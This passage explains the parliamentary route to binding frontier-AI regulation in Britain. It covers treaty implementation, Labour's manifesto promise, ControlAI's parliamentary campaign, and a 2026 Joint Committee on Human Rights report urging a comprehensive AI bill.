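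A treaty doesn't by itself change British law, so the government would normally need an act of Parliament to make companies observe a cap or admit inspectors. Members could amend that bill, which they can't do with the treaty. In 2024 Labour won office on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

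Pressure in Parliament has grown in the meantime. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, had supported a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, whose security experience may reassure colleagues who would dismiss a campaigner. But the Commons and Lords together have over 1,400 members, and it is much easier to sign a statement than to vote against one's own government.

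On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The government has to reply to the report but can reject its advice. The report focuses on harm to people's rights, and a bill based on it could regulate AI strictly without restricting how capable it becomes. But the bill would give Britain a regulator with experience of AI companies, which a later government would need if it joined an international limit.
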